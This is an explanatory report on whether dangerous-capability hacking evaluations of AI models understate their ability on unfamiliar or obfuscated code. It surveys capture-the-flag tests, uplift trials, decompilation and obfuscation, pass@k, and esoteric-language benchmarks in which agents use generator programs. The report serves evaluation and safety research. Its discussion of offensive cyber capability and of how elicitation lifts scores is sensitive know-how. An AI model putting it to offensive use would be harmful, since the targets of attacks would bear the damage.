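# Do hacking evaluations underestimate AI models on unfamiliar or obfuscated code?

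## What the tests measure and what makes code unfamiliar

Large language models can read, write and run software, and the same skills can be used to break into it. The companies that build the strongest models, and some governments, therefore test them for hacking ability, usually before release. These tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Most hacking tests use code in common languages and file formats, which also appear often in the models' training data. But much of the software that matters to attackers and defenders reaches them in compiled form, without the source code its programmers wrote, and sometimes its makers have scrambled it so that outsiders cannot follow it. A score on ordinary code might therefore understate the danger of a model that can work out a strange format on the spot, or overstate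 the danger of one that does well because the test resembles its training data.

### What a hacking evaluation is for

A typical exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle from hacking competitions in which the solver breaks into a prepared program or system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. Question-and-answer sets on security topics are also common. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) rates these sets useful for tracking a model during development, but cautions that they may not reflect what a skilled attacker can do.

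Test results inform decisions about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human involvement, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

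OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level, and that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, the company had decided that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that decision and said that parts of the model's development and release had been delayed by several weeks, and that only a small group of testers would at first get its advanced cybersecurity functions. A badly wrong score would have done harm, either by letting a dangerous model out too early or by needlessly keeping a useful one from defenders.

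Astra's tests measured what the model can do by itself. Uplift is something else: how much more people can achieve with a model than with the tools they already had. As a number, it is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Uplift is the difference between the percentage of people who complete an attack exercise with a model's help and the percentage who complete it with ordinary tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, in which half of the 157 participants had access to the leading models of 2025. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, the measured uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with a technical background.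 Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

Some of the same researchers then gave the same challenges to an AI agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running two of Anthropic's 2026 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that lets it run commands, edit files and see results. The models were also newer, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the harness. The comparison does show how quickly a modest uplift figure can go out of date. Once a novice can hand the whole task to an agent, the novice succeeds about as often as the agent does.

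Organizations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers count any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK institute has misuse by bad actors in mind, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. The baseline matters as much as the definition, because novices can already do some hacking with a search engine and free software. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes Amazon's critical threshold as whether a model lets a non-expert find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what existing public tools and research allow.

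### From source code to bytes and back

Breaking into a program usually starts with understanding it, and how hard that is depends on the form in which it arrives. Suppose a web shop uses this small function, written in the language C:

```c
/* standard delivery costs 5 */
int total_due(struct order *o) {
    return o->price + DELIVERY;
}
```

This is source code, the text a programmer writes. A compiler translates it into machine code, the numbers a processor executes. On an ordinary PC the function can come out as seven bytes, here in hexadecimal notation:

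```
8B 47 08 83 C0 05 C3
```

Compilation removes the comment and any notion of an order. Where the programmer wrote `price`, the machine code has only an 8, the distance in bytes from the start of the order record to the price. `DELIVERY` has become a 5. The function's name may survive in a separate symbol table, unless the maker strips that out too. A function that calculates how old a customer will be in five years could compile to the same seven bytes. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as many-to-one for this reason, and no tool can recover the original text from the bytes alone. Larger programs lose more. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) adds that loops and conditions turn into jumps, and that compilers merge and reorder code to make it faster.

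A disassembler turns the bytes into assembly language, one line per instruction:

```
mov eax, [rdi+8]
add eax, 5
ret
```

These instructions fetch the number stored 8 bytes into the record, add 5 and return the result. The tool can't recover anything the compiler discarded, and it can make mistakes because it has to decide which bytes are instructions and where each function begins and ends. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) notes that these decisions rely partly on rules of thumb.

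A decompiler goes further and produces something like C again:

```c
int FUN_00101139(long param_1) {
    return *(int *)(param_1 + 8) + 5;
}
```

The tool has recovered the function's structure, but it made up both names and doesn't show what the 8 means. The output is messier for longer functions. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists placeholder types, raw offsets and tangled "goto" jumps as typical. The reader also no longer sees the exact instructions and has to trust the reconstruction. That is riskier when a language model does the rewriting, because it can produce clean, readable code that behaves slightly differently from the original, as Kohli and colleagues warn.

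Reverse engineering is working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. It has been studied extensively for C programs on common processors. Of 116 machine-learning studies that Shimane and colleagues examined, 97 dealt with programs in a processor's own instructions. Kohli and colleagues also tested two off-the-shelf language models on programs compiled from other languages, including Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, and found that both the models and classical decompilers did much worse on them than on C. Familiarity is therefore a matter of degree. The extreme case is an unfamiliar format, which is a language, encoding or instruction set that was rare in a model's training data or absent from it. Some unfamiliar formats are bytecodes, compact instructions that an interpreter runs in place of the processor. Python and Java also use bytecode, but theirs has plenty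 of public documentation, while a bytecode invented for a single program has none.

### Code made hard to read on purpose

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. A formal definition in *Fine-Grained Static Detection of Obfuscation Transforms Using Ensemble-Learning and Semantic Reasoning* (2019) also requires that the new program not be drastically slower. Neither definition specifies how much harder the program must be to understand, or for whom. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) points out that the usual practical methods come with no proof of the protection they give. These methods were developed to hinder human analysts and their tools, and there is no reason to assume that the same things hinder a language model.

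Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), the public results page of a reverse-engineering test, describes protected programs that behave as they did before protection but that decompilers can no longer turn into readable code. Text inside the program appears only while it runs, and the program may detect the tools that analysts use to watch it. A compiled program with measures like these is called a protected binary.

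Virtualisation is a kind of obfuscation that translates a program into instructions for a made-up processor and ships an interpreter for them. Anyone who opened a virtualised copy of the shop function in a decompiler would see the interpreter, a general-purpose loop with no reference to orders or delivery. The addition of 5 would be somewhere in a block of data, encoded in instructions used nowhere else.

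### A calculator with three instructions

A toy version shows what reading such a language involves. Imagine a calculator whose display starts at 0 and which understands three codes:

| Code | Followed by | What the calculator does |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | a number | adds the number to the display |
| 02 | a number | multiplies the display by the number |
| 03 | nothing | shows the display and stops |

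Here is a program for it:

```
01 02 02 02 01 05 03
```

A reader who has the table can decode the program in a few seconds. `01 02` adds 2, so the display holds 2. `02 02` multiplies that by 2 to get 4. `01 05` adds 5, and `03` shows the result, 9. The byte 02 occurs three times in a row, first as a number, then as "multiply", then as a number again, so its meaning depends on its position. A reader who starts one byte late gets "multiply by 2", then "multiply by 1", then 05, which is not an instruction.

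In that exercise the format is documented. A language model given the table in its prompt can do the same. This is called in-context learning, which means picking up a task or language from material supplied during use, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Documented formats are hard mostly because of the bookkeeping, since seven thousand bytes give many more chances for error than seven do.

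If the reader has the calculator but not the table, they can run short programs and see what it displays. `01 07 03` displays 7, which fits both "add 7" and "set the display to 7". `01 07 01 01 03` displays 8, which rules out the second reading because that would give 1. The skill here is choosing good experiments, and the number the reader may run matters a great deal.

Without the table or the calculator, the reader has to infer the format from the bytes and any other available clues, perhaps a note that the answer was 9. Even someone who has guessed that 01 means "add" cannot tell whether 02 means "multiply by" or "raise to the power of", since 2 × 2 and 2² are both 4. The program `01 03 02 02 03` would show 6 if 02 means "multiply by" and 9 if it means "raise to the power of", but the reader has no calculator to run it on. A solver may fail here because it has too little evidence, so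 more examples would help, while greater skill might not.

A test designer who writes "custom bytecode" into a task can mean any of the three, and a model could score perfectly on the first and zero on the last. Most real virtualised software resembles the second. It needs its interpreter to run, so the two come together, and an analyst can usually execute the program and try to read the interpreter's machine code, though protections of the kind Vals AI describes make both difficult. A test that supplies only the bytes is therefore harder than the real situation in one respect, while a test that supplies a clean table is much easier.

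### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

A score is too low if evaluators withhold tools, time or effort that a real user would have. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through tools, prompts, time and computation. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract by using the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Not every developer does this much. Reflection ran its model Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Irregular and judged its attacking ability competent but clearly bounded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the harness was not tuned for security work. Attackers could tune it themselves, so the limit of Beam's ability may well be higher.

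The opposite error has two main sources. One is contamination, the presence of test material, or something close to it, in a model's training data. For a hacking puzzle, this might be a published solution. In reverse engineering, much less is enough, because a reader with even a rough idea of what a program is for knows what to look for. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) found that recognition can replace analysis. Contamination does not always explain a high score, though. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Astra still did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

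The other source is that real targets can be harder to read and attack than test material. They are often larger and may have several layers of protection. They may also have people actively defending them, which the systems in capture-the-flag challenges do not, so Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders.

The same test can have features that raise a model's score and others that lower it. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon used forty publicly released capture-the-flag challenges and scored the model on a single response to each. Using public challenges raises the score if the model recognizes them, but allowing only one response lowers it by leaving little room to run code and see what happens, as the calculator's second case requires. The score alone doesn't show which effect was larger. Unfamiliar formats make recognition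 less likely, but they also make the task harder and may stop the usual tools from working. Explaining a drop in score on unfamiliar code therefore requires a comparison that changes one of these at a time.

### How many attempts count

Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they run n attempts, at least as many as k, and count the number c that succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula for a single task, which evaluators then average over all tasks:

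pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k failed attempts. The fraction is therefore the share of picks that contain no success.

Say a model succeeds in one of four attempts, so n = 4 and c = 1. The reported score can be 25% or 100%, depending on k. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/4, or 25%. For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the result is 50%. For k = 4, the result is 100%, because only three attempts failed and any set of four must include the success.

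The formula assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, but in hacking tests they may not be. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so evaluators need to reset the system between attempts.

Even with clean attempts, pass@4 is less useful to someone who cannot tell which of the four is right. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to having an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best attempt. One of their models solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose an attempt, but only 44.5% when they chose the one in which the model had the highest average confidence. In the four-attempt example, a user who picks at random is back to a 25% chance of a correct answer.

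How much this matters depends on the task. An attacker who makes four attempts to get into a system will generally notice if one works, and the other three do little harm unless a defender notices them. An analyst with four different accounts of what an unknown program does has no similar way to tell which is right, and checking them may take as long as analyzing the program by hand.

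## Experiments in which models write rare languages from a prompt

Hobbyists have invented hundreds of esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles. Almost nobody writes real software in them, so models see little of them in training. Many have a published specification and an interpreter that can check a program automatically, which makes them a convenient stand-in for an unfamiliar format. A test that puts the specification in the prompt resembles the calculator exercise with the table of codes, except that the model has to write programs instead of reading them.

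### EsoLang-Bench

The best-known test of this kind comes from Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, which they published in March 2026 and revised in May. It has 80 short programming problems in four tiers of 20. An Easy problem might ask for the sum of two integers, a Medium one for a factorial, a Hard one for the number of primes up to N, and an Extra-Hard one for the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Models have to solve each problem in five languages:

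- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, and execution can run in four directions.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays, in which flattering words count as positive numbers and insults as negative ones.

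This Brainfuck program prints the letter A:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The eight plus signs set the first cell to 8. The loop in brackets runs eight times, each time adding 8 to the second cell and taking 1 from the first, so the second cell ends at 64. The rest moves to that cell, adds 1 and prints the character whose code is 65, which is A. Here is the same task in Whitespace, with S for a space, T for a tab and L for a line break:

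```
S S S T S S S S S T L
T L S S
L L L
```

The first line stores 65, written in binary with tabs as ones. The second prints it as a character and the third ends the program.

Every prompt contained documentation of the language, with its full instruction set and some worked examples. The models had no web access or tools. A program counted as correct only if its output matched on all six tests, character for character, with no partial credit. Sharma and Chopra compared five prompting strategies on GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2. Five models, five languages and 80 problems make 2,000 combinations per strategy, and the paper's main results add up as follows:

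| Strategy | What it adds to the documentation and the problem | Solved, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | nothing | 26 |
| Few-shot | three solved examples | 31 |
| Self-scaffolding | up to five revisions, guided by the interpreter's output | 46 |
| Textual self-scaffolding | up to five revisions, guided by a critic model | 30 |
| ReAct | a planner, a translator and a critic working in turn | 32 |

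The top models solved all the problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, the best result under any strategy was 11.2%, when GPT-5.2 solved nine Befunge-98 problems with self-scaffolding. The models solved only Easy problems in these languages, and none in Whitespace.

The revised protocol hides the six tests only in the zero-shot and few-shot runs. The other strategies use feedback that includes each test's input and expected output, so hidden tests don't explain the low scores there. The revision lists newer versions of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5) but reports the same 0 to 11.2% range as the original and the same p-values to three decimal places. Different models are unlikely to produce identical statistics, so it is unclear which versions produced the results.

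### Failing at syntax and failing at translation

Sharma and Chopra distinguish two types of failure. In the first, the model cannot write anything the interpreter accepts, as happened with every Whitespace program and roughly nine in ten Unlambda programs. In the second, the model knows the syntax but cannot translate an algorithm into it. The interpreter rejected only 12–20% of Brainfuck programs, while 55–65% ran and printed the wrong output. They suggest that a little training data is enough for a model to learn a language's syntax, but not to solve problems in it.

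The division is not clear-cut. According to Sharma and Chopra's project page for *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), 93.4% of the errors in Befunge-98 occurred at run time, often because the program never stopped. Such a program has valid syntax, and its algorithm may be sound except for one arrow that sends execution the wrong way.

Sharma and Chopra found that the models' text encoding preserves spaces and tabs well enough to reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly. The models failed because they kept adding visible text, such as an introductory sentence or formatting marks around the code, even when told not to. The interpreter rejected any program with visible characters, although Whitespace as originally defined ignores them. Ordinary prose would probably have broken the programs anyway, since the spaces between words count as code. Sharma and Chopra attribute the failure to the shortage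 of Whitespace programs in training data, but GPT-5.4, their example, solved all 80 Whitespace problems with no additional training data when it ran as an agent with tools in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). The zero score therefore mostly measures whether a model can write a program of invisible characters directly in its answer.

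### Can models learn a language from the prompt?

A workshop abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses the few-shot result to argue much more broadly that in-context learning mainly activates what a model already knows from training and is not genuine learning. If that were true in general, an evaluator could treat an unfamiliar format as a lasting obstacle.

The few-shot comparison can't support this. The paper puts the average gain from three examples at 0.8 percentage points, with p = 0.505, so chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. The results in the table show a smaller gain of 0.25 points, from 26 to 31 solved problems. But almost all the scores were zero, and on a test this hard a model can improve a good deal without getting any program completely right. Where models could already solve some problems, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 went from two to seven solved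 problems in Befunge-98, while the other models gained or lost one at most.

According to the original paper, the examples in the prompt do not reveal solutions to the test problems, but the revised version lists examples that are benchmark problems, such as "Sum Two Integers". If those problems stayed in the scored set, a model could have solved three per language by copying from the prompt. That would make 75 across all the models, but they solved only 31 problems in total. Either the list is wrong or the models failed to copy working programs, and both possibilities make the comparison weak evidence about learning.

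More importantly, the zero-shot prompt already contained the documentation and some worked examples, so the experiment measured the effect of adding three more examples. Testing what a model learns from the documentation would require comparing these results with those from a prompt without it.

Examples made a larger difference in another experiment. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) tested models on four other languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Wang and colleagues had a model write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. With solutions from DeepSeek, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on a problem set called EsoEval. In Minipy, accuracy rose from 51% to 65% on HumanEval, the problem set that Chen and colleagues published with their pass@k formula.

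These models started well above zero, so an improvement could show. Wang and colleagues also chose examples similar to the problem being solved, and the Pyth examples came from the same problem set as the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting a similar solution rather than from understanding the language better. An attacker who has a few solved examples in a strange format would benefit either way.

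### FORM with and without a manual

*LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) did test models without a manual. FORM is a rare but practical language that particle physicists have used since the 1980s to work with very large algebraic expressions. Chargeishvili gave models with publicly available weights a single attempt at each task, either with no help or with the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide. The table shows results for the three strongest general-purpose models on two of the test sets. Programs for the 100 open-ended tasks only had to run without an error, while programs for the other 22 tasks had to produce the right result.

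| Model | Ran, of 100: no guide | Ran, of 100: with guide | Correct, of 22: no guide | Correct, of 22: with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 65 | 7 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 55 | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0 | 48 | 9 | 12 |

With a few pages of documentation, the models went from writing no working programs to writing them for about half or more of the open-ended tasks. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from 0 to 34. This is in-context learning by the ordinary definition, and it is hard to reconcile with a general inability to learn from a prompt.

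Chargeishvili describes FORM as essentially absent from training data, but the models solved about a third of the 22 tasks without a guide, so they must have known some FORM already. He attributes the difference between this result and the score of zero on the 100 tasks to the type of task. The 22 resemble generic symbolic programming, while the 100 depend on idioms peculiar to FORM. A score of zero on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a language was absent from a model's training data.

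A program can also run without an error and still give the wrong result. Of the 100 open-ended tasks, 89 had a checkable reference result, and even with the guide, no general-purpose model matched more than 5.6% of these. This figure understates the models' ability, because many of the instructions didn't specify exactly what to compute. On 41 checkable tasks from a FORM tutorial, where the expected result was better defined, the best model got 22% right. The guide evidently helped more with syntax than with solving the problem, similar to the split Sharma and Chopra saw between Unlambda and Brainfuck.

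### Scarce data or awkward languages?

Esoteric languages are rare and deliberately awkward, and either property could explain why models struggle with them. The cause matters to evaluators who want to predict how models will do on, say, a company's private but sensible file format. Models should struggle with that format too if the cause is rarity, but they may handle it fairly easily if the cause is awkwardness.

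In an appendix to their revised paper, Sharma and Chopra argue that the low scores are due to the languages' rarity. They point out that AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open research problems, so difficulty alone does not explain the single-digit scores. Models also do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. In a different experiment, where models analyzed increasingly nested mathematical functions, performance declined gradually, whereas in the rare languages it drops to zero immediately after the Easy tier.

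None of these comparisons controls for how awkward the language is to write. An olympiad proof can be hard to find but easy to write down, and Rust's designers did not set out to make it hard to use. The sudden drop may also be a product of all-or-nothing scoring, which can make a gradual decline look abrupt. If a model gets each symbol of a program right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the program, it would complete a 50-symbol program 61% of the time and a 500-symbol program less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

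A comparison of Brainfuck and Befunge-98 suggests that a language's awkwardness matters. Sharma and Chopra describe Brainfuck as the best represented of their five languages, yet the highest score under any of the five prompting strategies was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. Two agents with tools did better in Brainfuck than in Befunge-98, so the order depends on the set-up. Most of the Brainfuck failures involved reading or printing decimal numbers. A Brainfuck program receives the input "5 7" as the character codes 53, 32 and 55. It has to convert the codes for the digits into values, add them, split 12 into two digits and print each digit's code. Befunge-98 has built-in commands for reading and printing whole numbers, so the core of the same program is `&&+.@`, though minus signs and spacing need some care.

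Sharma and Chopra can reply that this is scarcity too. They estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the Brainfuck programs online contain routines for decimal numbers. But people rarely write such routines because they are laborious, so scarcity and awkwardness occur together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that establishing the cause would require an artificial language whose complexity stays fixed while the amount of training data varies.

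Chargeishvili came close to that experiment with FORM. He fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, continuing its training on a small specialized set of 4,633 checked examples, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. On 664 fully specified calculations, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.7% with no guide in the prompt, while the best general-purpose model reached 75.5% with the guide. The language had not changed, so the lack of training data was clearly a major obstacle. The jump was so large partly because the training examples included many calculations of the same type, and the fine-tuned model got only 6 of the 41 tutorial tasks right. None of these papers reports a comparable result for Brainfuck or Unlambda, so the question remains open for those languages.

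### The limits on length and revisions

Sharma and Chopra capped each response at 32,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one). This is plenty for most programs, but Brainfuck programs can be extremely long. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent whose hand-written, 1,884-byte program for adding two integers failed. The agent used a Python script to generate a version that worked, which was 24,500 bytes long. Shorter solutions may exist, but a model that reasons at length before writing such a program could well hit the cap.

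The cap can't explain the failures on the simplest problems, though. Repeating a line of input takes only a few Brainfuck commands, and several other Easy problems have short solutions. In the zero-shot runs, no model solved more than two Brainfuck problems.

The limit of five revisions probably held the models back more. To show that the problems were solvable, one of the researchers wrote solutions to most of them using only the documentation and the interpreter, with no stated limit on tries. The models had no interpreter in the zero-shot and few-shot runs, and at most five rounds of feedback in the others. When Sharma and colleagues gave two stronger agents unlimited test runs but still made them write Brainfuck directly, the agents solved 27 and 29 of the 80 problems, compared with a best score of 5 with five revisions. The agents could also carry work over from one problem to the next,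 so the extra runs may not explain the whole difference.

### Using prompt-only results in an evaluation

For an evaluator, success from a prompt alone is more informative than failure. If a model writes correct programs in a rare language without being able to run them, a user can get the same result with little more than the model and a manual. A failure applies only to the set-up tested. Attackers have interpreters and time, and agents that have both score far higher on the same languages. A developer would be seriously mistaken to cite an 11% score as proof that unfamiliar code is a barrier to misuse.

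Prompt-only tests are still good for measuring how much a piece of information helps, because the evaluator controls everything the model sees. Running the same tasks with and without the manual, as Chargeishvili did, shows how much an attacker would gain by obtaining it. On the open-ended tasks, GLM-5.3 wrote 65 programs that ran when it had the manual and 0 when it didn't. A published score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless readers know whether the model had documentation.

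How well a model writes a language may also be a poor guide to how well it reads it. One wrong symbol can break a program, but an analyst who misreads one instruction may still work out what the program is for. A model could therefore be much better at explaining Brainfuck than at writing it. However, the programs in these tests solve textbook exercises, while a reverse engineer may face thousands of functions with no description of what any of them should do.

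## Experiments in which agents can run the unfamiliar code

People using an unfamiliar programming language normally write small programs and see what happens. In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues let six AI agents work this way on the EsoLang-Bench problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

### Six agents with an interpreter

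Anthropic's models ran in the Claude Code harness, OpenAI's in Codex, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode. Each agent had a folder, a command line, an interpreter and a short reference card for the language. It worked through all 80 problems in one session and could run its programs any number of times on inputs it made up. It could submit up to three programs for each problem, and a problem counted as solved only if one of them passed all six hidden tests.

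The table shows how many problems the agents solved in each language. The last column gives their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test in which models fix real bugs in Python projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
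| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

Sharma and colleagues ran every session two more times, and no count varied by more than two problems, so luck had little effect on the results. The row for Kimi K2.5 is less certain than the others because the paper's list of settings gives the identifier of a different model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

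On SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi is within three percentage points of Opus, but in the rare languages it is 76 points behind. The models' SWE-Bench scores may be close partly because of the test itself, since their scores are further apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. But GPT-5.4 mini scores slightly higher than Sonnet on Terminal-Bench, even though Sonnet solved twice as many problems as it did in the rare languages. A developer therefore can't infer from ordinary coding scores how well an agent will handle an unfamiliar format.

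The hidden tests came from the public EsoLang-Bench dataset, and Sharma and colleagues relied partly on instructions to stop agents from looking at them. Memorized tests are unlikely to explain the top scores, though, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came out no later than the month EsoLang-Bench appeared.

### Programs that write programs

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly avoided writing the language themselves. Sharma and colleagues call their strategy metaprogramming. It has four steps:

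1. The agent writes a generator, a program in a familiar language such as Python that outputs code in the rare language.
2. It runs the generator and saves the output.
3. It runs the saved program in the interpreter on several inputs.
4. If a result is wrong, it corrects the generator and produces the program again, leaving the Brainfuck itself alone.

A miniature generator for Brainfuck needs only two functions:

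```python
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) + "<" * (a - b)

def add_into(a, b):
    return "[" + go(a, b) + "+" + go(b, a) + "-]"
```

The function `go` writes the arrows that lead from one memory cell to another. `add_into` writes a loop that adds the number in cell a to cell b and leaves cell a at zero, if the program is at cell a when the loop starts. For example, `add_into(0, 3)` produces `[>>>+<<<-]`. If the agent later decides to keep the total in cell 40, it changes the 3 to a 40 and Python generates the right number of arrows. In a hand-written program of several thousand characters, the agent would have to find and recount every affected run of arrows, and a single miscount could break the program.

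Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 bytes. Its hand-written program failed on the fourth problem, which was addition. The inputs could be negative or larger than 255, the most a Brainfuck cell can hold, so Opus wrote a generator that stored each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits. In a separate recorded session, Opus started writing a generator immediately, but the first version couldn't handle negative numbers or numbers above 255.

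Opus kept its generator code and reused it. Its program for the next problem, multiplication, was 27,631 bytes long, and in the recorded session it set out to solve a least-common-multiple problem by combining routines from earlier ones. The 80 problems are therefore not independent tests. Dozens of them rely on code for handling numbers, which an agent can write once and reuse. An agent that never writes good code for this will fail nearly all of those problems, which probably explains some of the wide spread in the table.

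To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned them for the two strongest agents. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. According to the main text, nothing else changed, but according to an appendix, the ban also took away the command line. The agents could no longer write scripts to test their programs automatically, so the drop may overstate the effect of generators alone.

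The models could also solve Brainfuck problems without Python. When they had to write the generators in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 and Opus solved 63. With Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 79 and Opus solved 55.

The evidence for the other two languages, Whitespace and Shakespeare, is harder to interpret. According to Sharma and colleagues' project page, the ban had little effect there because agents solved the problems without a generator. But the paper's appendix describes an 84-line generator that Opus built for Whitespace before the first problem.

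### Giving the strategy to weaker models

Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the strategy to three weaker agents. They first gave the agents written advice, based on Opus's sessions, to build a generator, store numbers as decimal digits and test thoroughly. In a second experiment, they added a small library of working code, mostly taken from Opus, that contained no solutions to the problems.

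| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, but the code let Sonnet match Opus in Brainfuck and overtake it in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middling agents lacked the skill to write such code themselves, and that the idea alone helped them little. This fits the Brainfuck results well. It is less clear what helped in Befunge-98, because the only code listed for that language is a simulator for testing programs, and the agents already had an interpreter.

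The library came from successful sessions on the same 80 problems, so it contained routines those problems have in common, such as printing decimal numbers, and it might help less with other tasks. Still, the result matters for assessing cheap or freely available models. Sonnet's 15% in Brainfuck accurately measured Sonnet working alone, but a few files from a stronger model raised its score to 80%. A person could download such files once and use them with any model able to build on them.

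Extra effort did not make up for lacking this skill. Sharma and colleagues limited the number of test runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30 and compared the results with unlimited runs. Opus improved in both languages as the limit rose, Sonnet only in Befunge-98, and Haiku in neither. Opus also wrote less than Sonnet over the first 20 problems in each language, and in Befunge-98 it solved all 20 with about half as many tokens. If a model does not improve when an evaluator raises the limits, the evaluator may therefore have found a real limit on what the model can do alone, though not on what it can do with someone else's code.

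### From 1.9% to 99.7%

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems as an agent. Without tools but with documentation, Sharma and Chopra report that it solved six in the same four languages, or 1.9%. It is tempting to credit the tools with the whole difference, but the two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Prompt only | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | none | unlimited |
| Other tools | none | command line, file editing, other programming languages |
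| Submissions per problem | one | up to three, with the number of tests passed |
| Length of work | one response of up to 32,000 tokens | up to 32,000 tokens per turn, with no time limit |
| Earlier work | each problem separate | files carried over through all 80 problems |
| Documentation | instruction set and some worked examples | reference card with useful patterns and common mistakes |
| Instructions | return only the program | test thoroughly and keep trying until all submissions are used |
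| Form of the answer | typed directly as the response | saved as a file |
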